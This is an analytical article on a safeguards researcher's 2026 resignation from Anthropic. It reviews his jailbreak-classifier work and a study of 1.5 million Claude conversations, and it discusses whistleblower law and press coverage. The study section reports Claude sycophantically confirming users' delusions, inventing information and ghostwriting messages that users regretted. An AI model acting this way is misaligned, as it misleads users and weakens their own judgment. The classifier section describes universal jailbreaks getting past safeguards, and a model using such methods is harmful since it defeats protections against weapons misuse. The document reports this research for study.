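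The argument then considers an attacker without expertise, who would probably want dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months and would need a universal jailbreak to get them from a guarded model. Universal jailbreaks are hard to find. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. Many of the jailbreaks that testers found also made the model's answers worse. If an effective jailbreak became public, Anthropic expected to hear about it, because it paid up to $26,000 for reports and hired firms to watch forums and black markets. It could then retrain the classifiers, often within ten days. In one experiment, retraining on variations of known attacks reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic concluded that a highly effective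 public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

The weakest part of the case is that the human testers mostly attacked earlier classifiers. The ones in production were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer legitimate requests, so it warned that they might be less robust. However, a late version blocked 98.3% of a collection of previously successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for the system that had survived thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic also conceded that it had less protection against an attacker who needed only a little help. On the whole, the case is reasonable for the threat it describes, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether Anthropic chose the right threat to address.

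### The final project: 1.5 million conversations

The last project in the letter is clearly the study in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from January 2026, the month before Sharma left. It examines how often conversations with Claude risk disempowering users. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values.

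The researchers illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort this person's beliefs by persuading them that the land is worthless scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might distort their value judgement by leading them to accept that economic needs should come first, even though they care about the forest. Or it might distort their action by writing a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Under this definition, a driver who has GPS is no worse off for losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

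A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did after the conversation. The team therefore mainly measured "disempowerment potential", whether a conversation made such distortion possible, and rated it none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the rating is mild if the AI lets a wrong statistic pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. For value judgements, severe means the user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI. For actions, it means the user leaves the AI to make many decisions in different parts of their life.

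The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. No researcher read them. The team used Clio, which finds patterns in conversations without exposing what individual users wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest and helped to summarise groups of similar cases. To check Claude's ratings of conversations with Claude, the team compared them with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" rating as agreement even when a person would have chosen "severe". The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

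Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations in the week's sample, and in these Claude may have confirmed a delusion or invented information. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each rate was above one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would give 76,000 cases daily. Sharma and colleagues use the 100 million figure to illustrate a popular chatbot, not as a count of Claude's traffic.

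The rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. It was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those on health and wellness or on society and culture, and below 1% in those on software development. Because software development accounted for around 40% of all use, an average over all conversations greatly understates the problem in the topics where it is most common.

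In some cases, Claude told users who believed they were victims of organised stalking that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". It also wrote complete romantic messages for people, including emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later told Claude they regretted sending its words, saying "it wasn't me". The team found signs of real harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. They thought both figures were probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

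Sycophantic validation was the most common way of distorting beliefs, which connects Sharma's last project to his earlier one, as do the user ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This was true even when a user had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted or judged in ways they seemed to regret. A company that trained directly on thumbs-ups could therefore make its assistant more harmful without intending to.

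Anthropic's preference model didn't seem to favour disempowering answers the way users did. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored them with a standard preference model. Selecting responses by score barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This is better than amplifying the problem, but the model wasn't correcting it.

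Disempowerment potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may not be the cause, because the rise was gradual and the researchers could not separate the models' effect from changes in who left ratings or how much people confided in Claude. For instance, as models make fewer basic errors, complaints about those errors drop out of the sample and personal conversations make up more of it. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that Claude itself got worse.

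The study is also limited to one company's product, and it looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person who comes to depend on Claude over months. Sharma and colleagues found that the automatic summaries sometimes misrepresented the conversations, and cautioned against treating the rates as precise.

### How far the work explains the warning

The final project helps explain the letter's language. In it, Sharma and colleagues borrow Temple's phrase "the death of our humanity" to discuss what happens if people let AI make their judgements for them. They also cite Rob Burbea, Sharma's Buddhist teacher, for the idea that people must discover their own values. So the ideas in the footnotes were already part of his research before he resigned.

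The project also fits the letter's sentence about wisdom having to keep pace with power. The researchers suggest that people working with AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the results express the workers' values less faithfully. Businesses and culture might then become more productive while drifting away from what people care about. Someone who spent his last months at Anthropic on that possibility could easily conclude that humanity was gaining power faster than wisdom. But the data alone don't justify the whole warning. Severe problems in fewer than one conversation in a thousand are a good reason to improve an assistant, but concluding from them that the world is in peril also requires a theory about where society is heading.

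The bioweapons work gives even less support to the idea that Sharma had discovered an imminent danger. In the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic called the possibility of AI helping people make and use such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established". Sharma may have been more worried than that, and he knew things that the company removed from the public version. But his published work describes a series of defences that became harder to break and needed less computing power to run.

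The papers show only where pressures inside Anthropic might arise. Blocking requests annoys customers and running classifiers costs money, so Anthropic had to decide how much protection to give up for a cheaper and more convenient product. It also chose the looser of two readings of its own safety standard. A critic could see commercial pressure in both decisions, but Anthropic disclosed them and gave reasons, and any company that releases a model has to make similar trade-offs. Anthropic also turned on the stricter protections before it knew they were necessary, and it let Sharma publish an unflattering study of its main product a few weeks before he left. Nothing in the published work shows anyone at Anthropic asking him or his colleagues to put safety second.

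## Why did he give no details, and has he said more since?

The published research doesn't explain what pressures Sharma had in mind. The agreements he cited in the confidentiality footnote explain why no outsider has read the two documents describing those pressures. They explain less well why he gave no details at all, because someone who has to keep a memo secret can often still give an opinion on its subject.

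### The reasons he gave

Sharma gave a more personal reason in the Substack note. "There is a lot I want to share," he wrote, but he had learned from the reaction to the letter that words have weight, and he wanted his own to come from "a place of integrity and wholeness". He would say nothing for now so that he could "rest, reflect, and integrate". He added that he had intended this from the start, which fits his remark on X about becoming invisible.

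Sharma declined to comment to Forbes, according to *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can't Hack It*, a hostile post on the security blog flyingpenguin.

Even if Sharma had wanted to give an example, it would have been hard to do so safely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, described the problem in a 2024 discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests to the company. He felt welcome to discuss his views publicly as long as he made clear he wasn't speaking for Anthropic and gave away no secrets. But he routinely showed comments to several colleagues before posting them, and often redrafted them as well. He guessed that most of his colleagues didn't bother commenting publicly because it was "absolutely exhausting".

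Sharma was writing about pressure inside a company, which made details even harder to give. Examples of such pressure nearly always involve an internal decision, such as someone wanting to shorten a test or refusing to move a launch date. Removing the details that identify the decision would leave something very like the sentence he published.

Confidentiality doesn't explain why he chose not to criticise things that were already public, such as a product launch or a change to the company's safety rules. His wish to say a loving goodbye might explain it, or his concerns may not have come from any single public decision.

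### Keeping secrets and withholding criticism

A duty of confidentiality protects information. It stops a former employee from publishing an internal memo, even a flattering one, but lets them say that they think the company is reckless. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. Almost every technology company imposes confidentiality, which has legitimate uses, such as keeping a bioweapons classifier's weak spots secret. Non-disparagement clauses are harder to defend at a company whose products might endanger the public, because the people best placed to warn the public have promised not to criticize the company.

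The clauses became a scandal in May 2024 because of OpenAI. According to a first-hand description that Willison (2024) posted, OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from ever criticising the company, or even admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly acknowledged that his company, too, had included non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June. He also said it had never tied them to vested equity, so former employees had not risked their shares by criticising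 the company.

McCandlish told people who had already signed that they were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone raising concerns about safety. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. But Neel Nanda, a former employee, said that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that Anthropic released him from both the clause and the secrecy around it after he asked, and that he regretted having undervalued his freedom to speak when he signed. After his release, he said that he had nothing very disparaging to report.

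The 2024 statement left some gaps. McCandlish promised not to enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns, but he didn't extend that promise to all criticism. He also said that Anthropic would continue to honour its existing obligations, for instance under mutual agreements. Removing a clause from the standard contract also didn't automatically release people who had signed an older version.

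There is no public evidence that Sharma was under a non-disparagement clause. He could have been, since he joined in August 2023, before Anthropic began removing these terms, and if he started work in Britain before moving to San Francisco, he could have had one of the foreign contracts that included the clause. But he left twenty months after the removals began, was free to mention a clause if he had one, and mentioned only confidentiality as a restriction. He also criticised the company, though mildly, in front of millions of people, and it would have been odd to leave in the remark about constant pressures if a clause had been keeping him quiet. The company's statement on vested equity also makes it less likely that he was protecting his shares.

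Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he argued that competition pushes every leading AI company to invest too little in safety, citing incidents that the companies and outside investigators had already described publicly. Benton may have signed different terms from Sharma, and he had more reason to speak because he was joining an organisation that evaluates AI companies. Still, his post suggests that Sharma could have said more about pressure without disclosing the contents of either document.

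### What California law protected

The most relevant legal protection was California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, less than six weeks before Sharma left. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and bans materially false statements about those risks. It also protects certain employees who report dangers, even when the employer has broken no law. California's older whistleblower law, which covers every industry, protects only reports of suspected lawbreaking.

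The new law probably applied to Anthropic at the time, though this is slightly uncertain. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. As of 26 January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. But AI companies often keep these figures secret, and Hatfield-Dodds had strongly defended Anthropic's policy of not disclosing how it trains its models. The stricter duties for "large" developers begin at $500 million in annual revenue, which Anthropic easily exceeded. Anthropic also openly supported the bill, as Transformer reported in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Sharma was in a better position than outsiders to find out whether the law covered the company.

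SB 53 gives its extra protection to "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and injuries caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. The definition of a covered employee is vague, and a court may eventually have to clarify it, but almost any reading would include the head of a team building defences against bioterrorism. It excludes contractors, which is a serious gap because the industry often hires them to test models.

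A covered employee can report a violation of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk, under the definition reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger exists, so an honest, reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection.

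The law also specifies whom the employee may tell. The text of the section on Counsel Stack lists the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public. An employer may not make or enforce a contract that interferes with reports to the listed recipients.

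That ban on contracts would probably have helped Sharma more than the ban on retaliation, because Anthropic could not fire him once he had resigned. A company that breaks the whistleblower rules faces a fine of at most $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI considers far too small to deter a business of this size. An employee can also sue and, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, recover legal fees if they win.

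Federal law had no equivalent written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but in December Transformer judged it unlikely to pass soon. Existing federal rules on financial wrongdoing might protect an AI worker whose concern could be presented as financial, but a worry about values doesn't obviously fit that description.

### What he could have reported, and to whom

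How much of this would have helped Sharma depends on what was in the documents. Suppose, for illustration, that one of them showed that an amateur could reliably get past Claude's defences and obtain instructions for making a pathogen, and that managers knew this and released the model anyway. Sharma could have reported that to the attorney general. As long as SB 53 applied to Anthropic, the company could not have used a confidentiality agreement to stop him. He would have been best protected if he had done so before his last day, since the law is written for employees.

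Or suppose the documents showed that Anthropic had told the public one thing about how it managed catastrophic risks and done another. If SB 53 covered the company, a materially misleading statement of that kind would break the law, and any employee with reasonable cause to believe the company had made one could report it to the authorities, whether or not they worked on safety. The Institute for Law & AI considers this one of the act's main advances because it gives staff a protected way to correct a company's account of its own safety practices, though only by telling officials.

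The titles suggest something less dramatic. A paper arguing that deadlines keep cutting into safety work, and that more people should be able to see how the company makes decisions, describes neither a crime nor a specific danger. Even if he was right, Sharma would have struggled to show that SB 53 covered it. Many worries about AI have the same problem because they tend to be about probabilities and gradual change. If a company slowly became less cautious, the result might be a disaster, but nobody can point to the single incident in which more than 50 people would be hurt. It also isn't clear what the attorney general could have done with such a paper, since the Institute for Law & AI found no clear mandate for the office to intervene where no one has broken the law.

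SB 53 would not have protected him in any of these cases if he had posted the documents on X or given them to a reporter. Anthropic could have treated that as a breach of contract and sued him. It might not have wanted the publicity, but he would have been relying on its restraint. His statement in the footnote is therefore credible, because he probably couldn't publish the documents without breaking a promise the law would let Anthropic enforce. But he may still have had someone he could show them to.

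Sharma may have reported details privately under California's frontier AI law. Nothing suggests that he did, but his public silence isn't evidence that he didn't. The law exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, according to the bill summary on CalMatters, so a journalist could not obtain one through a records request. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips's *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

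### Anthropic's internal channels

Sharma was proud of his work on internal transparency mechanisms, but Anthropic has not publicly connected him with a particular one. Outsiders know more about the company's system for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He may or may not have worked on that system.

Anthropic had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) by the summer of 2024, but for a long time it published little about how the line worked. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy, though the company had named three internal channels for safety concerns and said it planned to share more. In December, Anthropic published a policy on RSP breaches and retaliation, becoming the second major AI company, after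 OpenAI, to publish a whistleblower policy.

Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches of the RSP anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers in the AI industry. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time the co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern him. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of how well the system works, which AIWI described as a first for a leading AI company. AIWI called the policy partial because it covers only suspected RSP breaches, and Anthropic had not published its policies on other kinds of misconduct.

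AIWI also gave a reason for caution about internal channels in general. According to figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, about 75% of successful whistleblowers had gone to their employer first, as had 95% of those who suffered retaliation. The 95% figure alone overstates the risk, because most people start by telling their employer, but the gap between the two figures still points to some extra risk in doing so.

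SB 53 added legal requirements to these voluntary arrangements. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. They must also give an employee who reports monthly updates and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a report.

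None of these channels was designed for the complaint in the letter. A team under constant pressure can still comply with every line of the RSP, leaving no breach to report. Someone worried about such pressure would want colleagues to be able to see how managers weighed a decision and challenge it before it became a violation. The title of Sharma's second document suggests roughly this.

### Since February 2026

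Sharma ended the Substack note with "You'll hear from me soon." Ten months later, in early December 2026, news coverage and web searches for his name showed no further statement from him about Anthropic. He may have written something on Substack or X that attracted no attention. An interview about his reasons or the release of either document would have been much harder to miss, because so many people had seen the letter.

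Reporters were still interested in him during those months. When Jacob Coxon's resignation set off a new round of articles in September, Lichtenberg mentioned Sharma's departure in Fortune. By then Sharma had been quiet for seven months, a long time given his promise to speak soon. But he had also said that he wanted to rest, and he had never promised that his next writing would be about Anthropic.

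## How did Anthropic respond?

Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work advancing AI safety research, and noted that he was neither the head of safety nor in charge of broader safeguards. CNN paraphrased the statement without quoting it or naming a spokesperson, so the original may have been longer.

No other statement about Sharma seems to have reached the press. Gizmodo asked for comment on the Monday and had no answer when it published. Global News carried no comment from Anthropic. In *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, a Fortune article of 19 February, Rogelberg (2026) quoted the letter and then wrote that Anthropic "did not immediately respond". A version of the article first ran in November 2025, so that sentence could be left over from then rather than refer to a second unanswered request about Sharma.

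News coverage also contains no public reply to Sharma from an executive or a former colleague. Colleagues may well have wished him luck on X, where such posts are easy to miss, but reporters would probably have covered a substantive reply.

### Was the correction about his role accurate?

The correction was accurate, as Anthropic's descriptions of its teams show. By early 2026 the company had divided its safety work among several groups, and Sharma led one of the smaller ones.

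Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards* listed Sharma's team as part of the broader safeguards organisation. That organisation employed specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

Dave Orr, who had come from Google DeepMind, led Anthropic's Safeguards team. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, Orr (2025) wrote that he had joined a few weeks earlier and was "leading the Safeguards team". His undated profile on the forum where he posted this calls him "Anthropic Safeguards lead", so he probably still had the job when Sharma left.

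Orr's recruitment post gives an idea of how the two groups' work differed. Sharma's researchers had developed and tested Constitutional Classifiers, the defence against jailbreaks. Orr's organisation built the classifiers that checked every turn of every conversation with Claude Opus, and had to decide what they should block. He gave cyberattacks as a hard case, because a request from someone testing their own company's security can look just like one from a criminal. To tell them apart, his staff needed to consider the prompt, the answer and what they knew about the account. The boundary between the groups was loose, though, since Sharma listed "actually putting those defences into production" among his achievements.

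Alignment Science, a separate group, mainly studied whether a model might behave badly, while Safeguards mostly dealt with people misusing models. Sharma's team did some of both, which may be why Anthropic introduced the team on the Alignment Science blog. Anthropic's *Research* page also listed a Frontier Red Team, which studied how the most advanced models could affect fields such as cybersecurity.

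Under the version of the policy in force when Sharma left, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and Dario Amodei, rather than any of these groups, made the final decision on whether a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger protections and whether the company could release it. Kaplan was also the Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to appointing one since the first version of the RSP. Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish in 2024, according to AI Productivity.

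Anthropic doesn't appear to have had a single head of safety. Kaplan came closest in formal authority, and Orr ran the larger safeguards operation. Sharma didn't write about either man in his letter, and nothing public suggests that Sharma could have vetoed a launch.

### Where the wrong title came from

CNN did not need the correction, since its article called Sharma the head of the Safeguards Research team. But Anthropic had reason to be annoyed with Business Today (2026) and NDTV, which both called him the head of AI safety in their headlines and then gave his real job in the first sentence.

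| Outlet | Sharma in the headline | Sharma in the article |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV | "Head Of AI Safety" | Head of the safeguards research team |
| Business Today | "Head of AI safety" | Head of the safeguards research team |
| PC Gamer | "Safety lead" | Leader of the Safeguards Research Team |
| The Decoder | "Head of safeguards research" | Head of "the group responsible for keeping AI models safe" |
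| Gizmodo | "AI Safety Researcher" | Head of the safeguards research team |
| Semafor | "Safety researcher" | "Safety researcher" |

The writers evidently knew what his job was. "Safeguards research" means little to someone who doesn't follow the industry, and whoever wrote the headlines probably wanted something shorter and more familiar. The Decoder made the opposite mistake, with an accurate title in the headline and an inflated description of his team underneath. (The American Bazaar got the title right but started calling him "Shah" in its second paragraph.)

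Sharma didn't encourage the mistake. He gave no job title in either the letter or the post on X.

Sharma didn't approve releases, and he may not have been present when Amodei and Kaplan made their decisions. This matters most to readers who suspected that a particular launch had driven him out. If the person who approved releases had resigned with a warning that the world was in peril, it would have been reasonable to ask what he had just approved or refused to approve.

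The correction matters much less to the values passage. Sharma managed researchers whose defences went into a commercial product, so he was well placed to notice pressure inside the company without being head of safety.

### What the company left unanswered

CNN's account of the statement doesn't address whether employees face the pressures Sharma described. It also doesn't mention the two documents in the confidentiality footnote or whether Anthropic had adopted anything he proposed in them.

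Anthropic could have settled questions about the documents by publishing them, with redactions if necessary, or by letting Sharma do so. There are good reasons not to, since a paper on planning for "high-risk worlds" might reveal security weaknesses or plans that a competitor could use, and employees may write less frankly if they expect the company to publish their memos. Still, Sharma himself wanted to share the documents, and only the company could give permission.

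It is harder to tell whether Anthropic adopted his proposals, though his pride in the transparency mechanisms suggests that he made at least some progress on them. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that it shared the unredacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, with all full-time employees, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose the board. The title of his second document calls for roughly this kind of openness. But no public source connects the roadmap to Sharma, and Anthropic could have had many other reasons to share it with staff.

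Orr, a colleague of Sharma's, had written about the same subject in a recruitment post months before the letter. He found the transparency inside Anthropic "astounding for a company this size", but admitted he might be in a honeymoon period. Sharma had been there much longer and thought the company needed more. They could both have been right, since a company can tell its employees a lot and still give them little power to hold anyone to account.

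It isn't clear what happened to Sharma's team either. By spring 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for a new group called Safeguards Labs. The job posting *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* described the group as prototyping new safety methods and testing them on part of Claude's traffic before wider use. This sounds close to what Sharma's researchers did, but the new group may have replaced his team, absorbed some of it or had nothing to do with it.

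The charitable explanation for the thin statement is discretion. Employers seldom discuss why someone left, partly to protect the person's privacy and partly to avoid a quarrel. Sharma had been gracious to his colleagues, so a long rebuttal would have looked unkind, and he had given the company very little to rebut. Any comment on the documents would have led reporters to ask for copies.

A critic would say that Anthropic avoided the substance of Sharma's letter. It used its one known statement to say that he was less important than some people thought, and it gave that statement to an outlet that already had his title right. Readers could easily take that as a reason to discount his warning. Without revealing anything about Sharma or his papers, the company could have added that commercial pressure is real and that it wants employees to speak up about it.

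Discretion is the more likely explanation for most of this. A press officer who had seen "head of AI safety" in headlines since Tuesday would naturally correct it in the next statement, and CNN may have left out other parts of what the company sent. But the critic has a point about the missing sentence on pressure, since respect for a former employee's privacy is no reason to avoid the subject he raised.

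Anthropic's staff spoke more openly about a later resignation. When Jacob Coxon left in September 2026, warning about the danger of AI, two current employees publicly backed some of what he wrote (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, also agreed and said he was speaking for himself.

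This shows that employees could sometimes respond publicly to a departing colleague's criticism. But they could confirm Coxon's claim that people who build AI believe it could cause human extinction without discussing company business. To usefully confirm Sharma's remark about pressure, a colleague would have had to describe what happened at work.

### What Amodei said about commercial pressure

In the same week as the letter, Amodei spoke about commercial pressure in terms that sound much like Sharma's. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff we do", which he thought was more than other companies did. He said the pressure to survive economically "while also keeping our values"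 was "just incredible".

Amodei was answering a question about programming tools. Patel had brought up a study in which experienced developers felt more productive when they used AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous. He said the company was trying to keep growing its revenue tenfold each year while paying for its safety work, so it had no time for tools that only made people feel productive. He brought up this pressure as evidence that Claude speeds up programming.

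Neither man mentioned Sharma in this exchange, and Amodei may not have known about the resignation when he spoke. He referred to the revenue Anthropic had added in January, so the recording probably dates from the end of that month or later, but it could have come before the letter.

The news reports left out much of this context. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, presented the remark as an admission that the company "struggles to balance safety with profits", without mentioning the question about programming. Two days later, Rogelberg put a similar summary shortly after a long quotation from Sharma's letter. She didn't call it a reply, but a reader could easily have taken it for one. Amodei had said that keeping the company's values under pressure was hard, not that Anthropic had failed to keep them.

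Even so, the remark supports the most literal part of the values passage, since Amodei, the chief executive, described intense pressure on a company trying to keep its values. He also named a source of the pressure, which Sharma had not. The two men could still disagree about how well the company was coping.

Amodei described how the pressure arises in another part of the interview. An AI company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them, so it must guess its future revenue. Anthropic's had grown from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If it assumed that this would continue, it could commit to $1 trillion of computing a year for the end of 2027. But if revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If it bought too little, it would be unable to serve all its customers. He therefore aimed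 lower, but any amount he chose would still commit Anthropic to bringing in enormous sums on schedule. A safety measure that delayed a product or drove away customers would make that harder. (The last step is an inference. Amodei was explaining why he didn't buy more computing power, and he didn't connect it to safety.)

Amodei made his clearest public statement about the commercial race's effect on safety before Sharma resigned. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he wrote over the winter break, he predicted that the race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", in a passage that Lockwood reproduced. Autonomy risks come from AI systems acting on their own in ways people don't want. He believed only legislation could solve the problem. Semafor reported that in January he also told the audience at Davos that AI was advancing too fast and called for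 regulation to make the leading companies slow down.

None of this can have been a reply to the letter, but it is closer to Sharma's complaint than anything Anthropic told CNN. The main difference is that Amodei was making a prediction about the whole industry, while Sharma was describing what he had already seen at one company. Amodei also looked for a remedy outside the company. Rogelberg reported that, in the week of the letter, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. Sharma's papers, judging by their titles, were about what Anthropic could change by itself.

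At the end of the interview, Amodei did talk about openness inside the company. He estimated that he spent a third or more of his time on Anthropic's culture. Every two weeks he spoke to the staff for an hour about the company and the wider world, and then took questions. He also answered concerns from internal surveys in a Slack channel, where he wanted to acknowledge problems without the "defensive communication that often is necessary in public".

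If that is accurate, Anthropic's employees may have heard a much fuller response to Sharma than CNN did, though no account of such a response has become public.

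## How did commentators read the vague warnings?

With Sharma silent and Anthropic saying little, reporters and bloggers had to interpret the letter themselves. Some thought he was accusing the company of straying from its principles. Others saw a lament, a bid for attention, a man leaving to write poetry, or another sign of trouble across the AI industry. Most of these readings have some support in the text. South First's view, that he was resigning on moral grounds without accusing anyone, fits it best, though South First gave too little weight to the remark about pressure. Many accounts also erred by paraphrasing the values passage loosely or omitting the confidentiality footnote.

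### The charge that Anthropic had drifted

The Decoder gave one of the harshest readings. It presented the resignation as a sign that Anthropic was starting to feel "the OpenAI effect", in which the need to raise billions of dollars forces a company into compromises. Its examples were accepting money from authoritarian regimes, working with the US Department of Defense and the data-analysis company Palantir, and praising Donald Trump. It wrote that Sharma "suggests" Anthropic has drifted from its founding principles.

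Sharma's remark about pressures gives this reading some support, but he mentions none of The Decoder's examples. The article lists them just before his resignation and the quotation from his letter, so a reader could easily think he left over those decisions. Some of them may well have bothered him, but his resignation and letter don't make them any more or less serious as evidence about Anthropic.

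Other writers made the charge more tentatively. Gizmodo wrote that Sharma "seemed to suggest" that Anthropic was not living up to its image as the "good" AI company. According to NE Herald, many of the AI researchers and commentators who discussed the post suspected that he left because of compromises on safety. Their shared suspicion is much weaker evidence than one person's separate knowledge of a compromise would be, since they were presumably all inferring it from the same letter.

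### How paraphrase changed the claim

Sharma wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let "our values govern our actions" in himself, in society, and "within the organization, where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Several outlets paraphrased this.

| Outlet | Its version | What it added or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The Deep Dive | The company "struggles to let its stated values govern its actions" | Dropped Sharma and society |
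| The American Bazaar | He "insinuated" that Anthropic's practice differs from its public talk about safety | Added a charge of hypocrisy |
| The Decoder | He "suggests" Anthropic has drifted from its founding principles | Added a decline over time |
| Global News | He expressed "grave concern about the erosion of guiding principles" | Added a decline over time |

The Deep Dive stayed closest to the letter, and "struggles" is a fair word for something Sharma found hard. But its paraphrase attributes the difficulty only to the company, while Sharma described one that he shared with his colleagues and most other people. Its supporting quotation also stops just before the words about broader society.

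The American Bazaar went further, contrasting what Anthropic says with what it does. That contrast is the outlet's own, since Sharma doesn't discuss what Anthropic tells the public. A company could be entirely candid about its safety work and still put its staff under pressure.

The word "erosion" in the Global News version probably came from Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had just left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. The same article quoted her on a possible "erosion of OpenAI's own principles", then attributed concern about eroding principles to both her and Sharma, applying her phrase about OpenAI to his view of Anthropic.

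None of these four outlets wrote that Anthropic had abandoned its values, but The Decoder's headline, which had Sharma warning of "declining company values", comes close. The descriptions shift in small steps from people facing pressure, to a company that struggles, to a company whose principles are wearing away. Each step is a reasonable guess, but the last implies that people gave in to the pressure, which Sharma's wording leaves open. Even South First, which was more careful than most, wrote at one point that the letter describes "pressure and values drift".

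Some paraphrases changed the remark's meaning without making it harsher. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that Sharma "constantly felt" the pressures, which turns a statement about "we" into one about his own feelings. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* opened with a summary, which NDTV labelled as AI-generated and reviewed by its newsroom, that described him as warning of "challenges in aligning AI with core values". Sharma was writing about people failing to act on their values, not about getting a machine to follow them.

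MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East put "global risks intensify" in quotation marks when explaining why Sharma left. The phrase doesn't appear in his letter. It is a passable summary of his worry, but readers would naturally take it for his own wording.

### Lament or vaguepost?

South First read the letter as a "moral resignation" and wrote, "It does not accuse. It laments." The letter's wording mostly supports this reading. South First also gave a good explanation for why the letter spread. The letter was "emotionally specific but institutionally non-specific", so readers could fill the gaps with what they already believed about AI companies.

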